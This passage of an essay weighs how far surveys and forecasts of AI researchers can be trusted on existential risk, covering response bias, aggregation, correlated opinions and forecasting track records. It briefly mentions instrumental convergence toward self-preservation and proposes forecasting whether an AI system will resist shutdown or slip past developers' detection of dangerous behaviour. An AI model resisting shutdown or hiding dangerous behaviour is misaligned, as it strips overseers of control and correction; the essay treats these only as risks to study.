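A low response rate biases a survey only if people's opinions affect whether they respond. AI Impacts did more than the UCL team to prevent this. It paid respondents, and its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. AI safety specialists were probably keener to take part, but only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

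Some researchers, like Dietterich, stay away because they dislike the questions, which may bias the results in the other direction. The only evidence AI Impacts has on how many do so is a tiny informal poll, in which two of twelve people who declined the 2024 survey gave such reasons. Grace says the poll suggests something like 10% of non-respondents, but she thinks the true share is probably lower. Even if it were 10%, and all of these people would have put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, about 53% of everyone invited would still put it at 5% or more, assuming the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered. The median would not move. It would fall below 5% only if such people made up about 14% or more of everyone invited, which is possible but would be a fairly large boycott.

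Respondents who could hardly remember thinking about the question gave the same median answer as everyone else, and those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. The first result is the best evidence that enthusiasts did not inflate the median. It is also a reason to doubt that the median reflects expertise, because people who have hardly thought about a question are probably not drawing on specialist knowledge when they answer it.

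Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed researchers' knowledge of the arguments about AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 replied. Of these, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But Field reports that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. The detailed results suggest a higher figure, since 37% said they knew at least a little about it. The respondents least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such concepts.

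Field infers that better explanations of the basic concepts would help. Some people may be unconcerned because they have never encountered the arguments. But people who find the arguments implausible at first sight also have little reason to learn the vocabulary, which would produce the same correlation. People who know a term can still be wrong about it. Field's respondents fell into two broad camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can always switch off and one that sees it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. We can't tell which view is more accurate by counting how many people hold each.

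### What the majority believes

Condorcet's theorem is about votes, but these researchers gave probabilities. We could turn the probabilities into votes by counting how many respondents think an extremely bad outcome is more likely than not. Since the mean was 9%, at most 18% of respondents can have given it a probability of 50% or more, so a large majority would vote no. They would also vote no if everyone had answered one in a million, but most people would want to treat a 5% risk of extinction very differently from a one-in-a-million risk. Turning the answers into votes therefore loses the most useful part of them.

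Which majority one reports depends on the probability threshold one chooses. In 2023 most respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, but most also gave them less than 10%. On the question about losing control, a bare majority gave a chance of 10% or more. Either side of the debate could also quote majorities from other questions. Seventy per cent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016, while 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings. In Field's survey, 43% called catastrophic risks generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have said this while also saying that researchers should be concerned about those risks.

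The choice between median and mean matters too. For the extinction question with no time limit, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. The mean is the right summary for a novice who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be the one worth following. The median is safer if some of the high answers are careless, but it wouldn't change even if everyone above it answered 99%.

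Neither figure is necessarily the credence a novice should adopt. If thousands of researchers all based an estimate of 5% on the same evidence, their estimates together support a credence of about 5%, as with Weatherson's marbles. If each had separate evidence, the result depends on their credence before they saw it. Suppose two researchers each began at 1% and found different evidence that raised them to 5%. Together their evidence supports about 22%. If they had each begun at 20% and their evidence had lowered them to 5%, it would support about 1%. None of these surveys included a question about respondents' initial credences.

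### Whose opinion to count

Estimates of the risk vary much more between groups than between versions of a question. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% band for a Harvard audience that answered a version of ESPAI's extinction question before hearing the speakers. Few people would call that audience more expert than the AI authors who said 5%. People who came to the event were probably more worried to begin with, and the question and date also differed.

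The safety leaders' estimates are harder to weigh, because these people probably know the arguments better than anyone. But people usually go into AI safety because they already think the danger is serious, and organisers tend to invite people who share their concerns. Such a group would be likely to give a high median estimate whether or not the risk is high, so the likelihood ratio of that result can't be large. Selection pushes the estimates of general AI researchers the other way, since someone convinced that the technology will be a disaster is less likely to spend a career improving it. Leaving out the safety specialists would therefore not produce an unbiased sample.

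Even among technical researchers, answers vary by field and year. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of authors from two machine learning conferences in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey, 36% of computational linguists found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. More recent work seems to find more concern. In 2023, 35% of ESPAI's respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 39% said that faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The Attack Surface, a newsletter about AI, describes interviews in which 20 of 25 people ranked the automation of AI research among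 the most severe and urgent risks. Opinion may have changed, but these are different people answering different questions, and repeating the ESPAI questions would be a much better test.

The definition of a catastrophe can matter more than the choice of experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, people answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can cost that much, so the result is less alarming than it sounds next to ESPAI's. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above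 85%, but many of them overlap, so they are surely not independent. The experts' opinions are also less independent of each other because they revised them between rounds.

### How independent the answers are

If the errors in ESPAI respondents' estimates have a correlation of even 0.1, their 2,778 answers are worth about ten independent ones under the formula for correlated estimates. Nobody has measured the correlation, but there is reason to expect one because the respondents learned from the same textbooks, publish at the same conferences and read about the same models. Those who took their first degree in Asia also gave higher median probabilities of extinction than the rest, which suggests that where people trained affects what they believe.

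All the 2023 respondents had also just lived through the launch of ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI risk. But the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, so they do not seem simply to have echoed the letters.

Shared assumptions about the speed of progress may matter even more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts put the risk of a deadly AI-related global catastrophe about five times higher if AI advances rapidly than if it advances slowly. If a whole field underestimates how fast AI will advance, most of its members will underestimate the risk too, and surveying more of them won't correct the error.

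Language models are an extreme example of agreement without independence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, posed ESPAI's extinction question to 241 language models from 33 developers. They typically answered about 10%, probably because their training data include published polls of experts. Their answers therefore shouldn't count as the opinions of 241 more experts. Human researchers read the polls too, and some may answer 5% in a future survey because they remember that AI researchers gave that figure before.

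Employers' interests are another possible common cause. AI companies benefit from having researchers who think the risks are manageable, while safety organisations depend on people taking the risks seriously. The UCL team found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. However, Karanam reports that existential risk was the greatest worry of about 3% in both industry and academia, and in ESPAI both groups had medians of at least 5%. The direct effect of working for a company therefore looks small. Comparing industry with academia would not reveal a bias shared by the whole field, because many academics collaborate with companies or hope to join them.

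Statements against an employer's interest should count for more. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI development might outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. The signatures are good evidence that concern is common inside the companies, but weaker evidence of dissent, because, as The Attack Surface notes, Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed. A petition also records only the people who agree with it, so it cannot show what share of staff are worried.

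The same problem affects the estimates that individual researchers make public, because those who think the risk is negligible have less reason to announce a number. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%, with no stated time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The three estimates also have different time limits and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless.

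Polls of lab staff also depend on who chooses to stay. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who prioritise safety to leave the frontier labs. Suppose that a lab has 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom think the risk of extinction is at least 10%, and that half of those 300 leave. The share who think so drops from 30% to about 18%, although nobody has changed their mind and no new evidence has appeared. A newspaper could report that concern inside the lab was collapsing. Comparisons of lab polls over time therefore need to account for the people who have left, ideally by polling them too.

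### A formal consensus

Instead of giving private guesses in a survey, researchers could work out a joint position. In October 2025 the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani proposed that NeurIPS build a formal scientific consensus on AI policy. The best-known body of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors assess the published evidence and respond to reviewers' objections. A similar process for AI would require participants to study arguments that many of Field's respondents had barely heard of. On Goldman's account, their agreement would then be stronger evidence, because each would have had a chance to notice the others' mistakes.

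A joint NeurIPS report would not remove the influences on their judgment that all the participants share. NeurIPS authors have similar training, and many work for the companies whose products they would be assessing. The wish for a united report would also give doubters a reason to go along with their colleagues, which is the danger Wright describes. NeurIPS could reduce these problems by collecting each participant's own estimate before any discussion, publishing dissents, and giving economists, security specialists and other outsiders a real part in the process. Even so, it would do better to start with narrow questions, such as whether a particular safety test detects what it is supposed to detect. Researchers can settle those with experiments, whereas a committee might agree on a probability of extinction only because its members were tired of arguing.

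## How accurate collective forecasts about AI have been

Surveys record what AI researchers believe, but a novice also needs to know how competent they are to judge. Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence, and some of the researchers' shorter-term forecasts can now be compared with what happened. Experiments where the right answers are known also help, because they show how crowds behave.

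### Crowds that see each other's answers

Forecasters usually hear what other forecasters think. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how this affects accuracy by asking 144 people simple estimation questions. Some saw the average of the others' answers, or all of the answers, before guessing again. Their estimates moved closer together, but the average did not become more accurate. They also grew more confident, and the truth tended to fall near the edge of the range of answers. Anyone who took the narrow range as a sign of reliability would have been misled.

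Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) seemed to find the opposite. They placed people in online networks of 40, asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal, and let them revise their answers after seeing their neighbours' answers. People in a control group revised alone. The group's estimate improved in decentralised networks, where everyone had equal influence, but could get worse in centralised networks, where one person had far more influence than the rest.

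Influence can improve a group's average guess if people with better first guesses change them less. Suppose the right answer is 100 and two people guess 90 and 50, averaging 70. If the first keeps their guess and the second moves halfway towards it, the average rises to 80. In a centralised network, the result depends much more on whether the person at the centre is right.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Lorenz and colleagues mainly found that influence failed to improve the average, not that it made the average much worse. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experimental datasets covering 2,885 people. They found that the effect of centralisation depends on how the first guesses are distributed, so no kind of network is always best. AI forecasting probably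 resembles a centralised network in some ways, since a few famous researchers' predictions reach nearly everyone in the field.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

Some ESPAI respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast for each question reaches a 50% chance.

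| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons and the last job that machines would take over, and thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have made full automation seem more remote.

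Each respondent also described progress in their own area of AI. If progress continued at the same speed, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This estimate fits the date for tasks much better than the date for occupations.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that people have quoted the forecast date for automating tasks far more often than the one for automating occupations. He recommends combining the answers to both questions, which gives a 50% chance of full automation by 2073, and showing how much respondents disagree. The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

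A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents named the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34. In the raw answers, the median respondent in the first group expected a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent in the second gave a 30% chance for the same period.

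AI Impacts assigned the wording at random, so the two groups should have had the same beliefs on average. Their errors must add up to at least 17 years, whatever the best-supported date was. A larger survey would not reduce these errors, because the wording is a common cause that pushes everyone who reads it in the same direction. People with a settled, well-founded estimate would give roughly the same answer to either wording. Many respondents were probably working out an estimate on the spot, and their competence on such questions can't be high.

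Comparisons between surveys that use the same wording are more informative. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was sooner than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022, so opinion really had shifted. But it has not always shifted toward earlier dates. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) resurveyed participants from the 2016 survey in 2019 and found that their combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076. Large revisions are reasonable after large surprises, but a novice who adopted the researchers' date in any one year would have had to move it by more than a decade soon afterwards.

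### Which milestones came early

Some of ESPAI's forecasts for narrower milestones can already be checked, unlike a forecast for 2047. In February 2023 a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a think tank, checked the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey. The median answers implied that AI would have reached about nine of them by then, and he judged that it had reached ten.

He calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the forecasts. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of each event and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The respondents would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it to take two-thirds as long.

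However, someone who gave every milestone the same 28% chance, which also implies about nine successes, would have scored 0.22. The respondents judged the overall pace of progress well, but did only slightly better than this uniform forecast at judging which milestones would come first. AI had reached four of the eight milestones they gave at least a 50% chance, and six of the other 24. The scoring probably understates their skill a little, because it rounded most forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%. Progress was faster than they expected in writing and coding but slower in games and robotics, so their errors partly cancelled out.

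Even this modest success may have been luck. A commenter on the post, who had found a similar result for 2016, thought the 2022 answers were far worse. Respondents still expected several milestones to be five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached a few months later and at least one that AI had already reached.

One forecast in the 2023 survey missed by much more. Respondents estimated when AI, given a list of famous open problems in mathematics such as the Millennium Prize problems, could "solve one without more input from humans". The preprint by Grace and colleagues reports a 50% chance within 27 years, or by 2050. Respondents expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel about 20 years earlier.

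In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, so people may dispute whether the agents had no human input. For the expected gap of 20 years to have been right, AI would have had to be able to write a bestseller by about 2006. The survey also counted a milestone as feasible once a leading lab could achieve it in less than a year, which makes the forecast look slightly worse still.

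One early arrival does not refute a 50% date, because anyone who gives an event a 50% chance by 2050 should also give it some chance of happening much sooner. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals by 2066 and a 10% chance by 2026, so reaching that milestone in 2026 would be surprising but would not show that the forecast was wrong. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, so AI should manage a few of them very early even if the forecasts are well calibrated, and critics will naturally cite the forecast that missed by the most.

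Many misses in the same direction would be harder to excuse. Suppose that 20 milestones each had a 10% chance of arriving by now. If they were independent, the chance of ten or more arriving would be about seven in a million. If they all depended entirely on the general pace of AI progress, they would arrive together, and the chance would be 10%. A run of early arrivals therefore suggests that forecasters shared one mistaken assumption about pace, rather than making separate mistakes about novels, theorems and code. Ten early arrivals would then be much weaker evidence against the forecasters than ten independent errors.

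### AI experts and superforecasters

AI researchers know the technology, but they may not be good at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought experts together with superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report these medians:

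| Group | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' median, though it was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 10%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) report in *Forecasting Existential Risks* that the views of experts and superforecasters hardly converged, even though participants spent months exchanging arguments and had incentives to persuade each other. If each group had regarded the other as equally competent to judge this question, both should have moved towards the middle. Apparently neither group thought that the other's strengths were the ones that mattered.

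In 2025 the Institute scored the tournament's short-term questions. The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of performing at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Knowing the field seems to have helped the experts, on this question at least.

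The Institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which it regularly asks the same experts new questions about AI. This can show whether people who forecast well one year also do so the next, which surveying different people each time cannot.

### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop in 2025. The website AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were not a representative sample of AI researchers. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task, and three quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes. Half the survey was about benchmarks, standard tests of AI systems.

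| Benchmark | Best score before 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

These are good forecasts, since two of the medians were almost exactly right even though most of the scores rose a lot during the year. The forecasters underestimated Cybench by 20 percentage points, partly because some expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skills.

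The forecasters did worse on events outside the benchmarks. Although they were unusually optimistic about AI progress, they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of only $16 billion, and the companies reached about $30 billion. An outdated starting figure explains only part of this error. The forecasters also overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

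Respondents to the survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI raised both ratings. Respondents gave only a 30% chance of a rise in the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but OpenAI raised that too. Many of them had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help in creating such threats. The ratings are the company's own judgements, so predicting them correctly is not the same as predicting harm correctly.

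### From capabilities to catastrophe

Skill at forecasting AI capabilities could carry over to forecasting catastrophe, because people who forecast well on one topic tend to do better than average on others, and because how dangerous AI becomes depends partly on how capable it becomes and how soon. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance, for an overall risk of 3.6%. If they raise the chance of rapid progress to 80% after seeing the forecasting record, their overall estimate should rise to 8.4%, even if they learn nothing new about how AI might cause harm.

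However, faster progress also leaves less time to prepare and may produce better defences, and a forecaster has to weigh these effects against each other. The chance of a catastrophe depends on whether people can control advanced systems and on how companies and governments respond. Forecasting benchmark scores gives little practice at judging either. Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers may not be experts in the non-technical influences on AI's future. The 2025 forecasters were noticeably better at predicting benchmark scores than revenue or public opinion, which are much simpler social questions than whether humanity will keep control of AI.

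Rethink Priorities found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast accurately over a few years are also accurate over decades. Short-term forecasters can often extend a recent trend, but there is no series of past AI catastrophes to extrapolate from. Forecasters also get no feedback on their predictions of such a catastrophe until it is too late to use it.

People who disagree about the long term have so far differed little in short-term accuracy. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines that could do every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. In the Persuasion Tournament, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on short-term questions despite their eightfold disagreement about extinction. If people on both sides of a dispute are equally likely to have a good record, such a record has a likelihood ratio of about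 1, and a novice cannot use it to decide which side to believe.

If humanity survives to 2100, that will be almost no evidence about whether the superforecasters or the AI experts judged the risk better. The superforecasters gave survival a probability of 99.62% and the AI experts 97%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 in the superforecasters' favour. Forecasts about earlier events on which the two groups disagree would be more useful, such as whether an AI system will resist being shut down outside a test, or whether developers will detect dangerous behaviour before releasing a model. Success on these questions would be better evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophe than success at predicting AI systems' next scores in mathematics.
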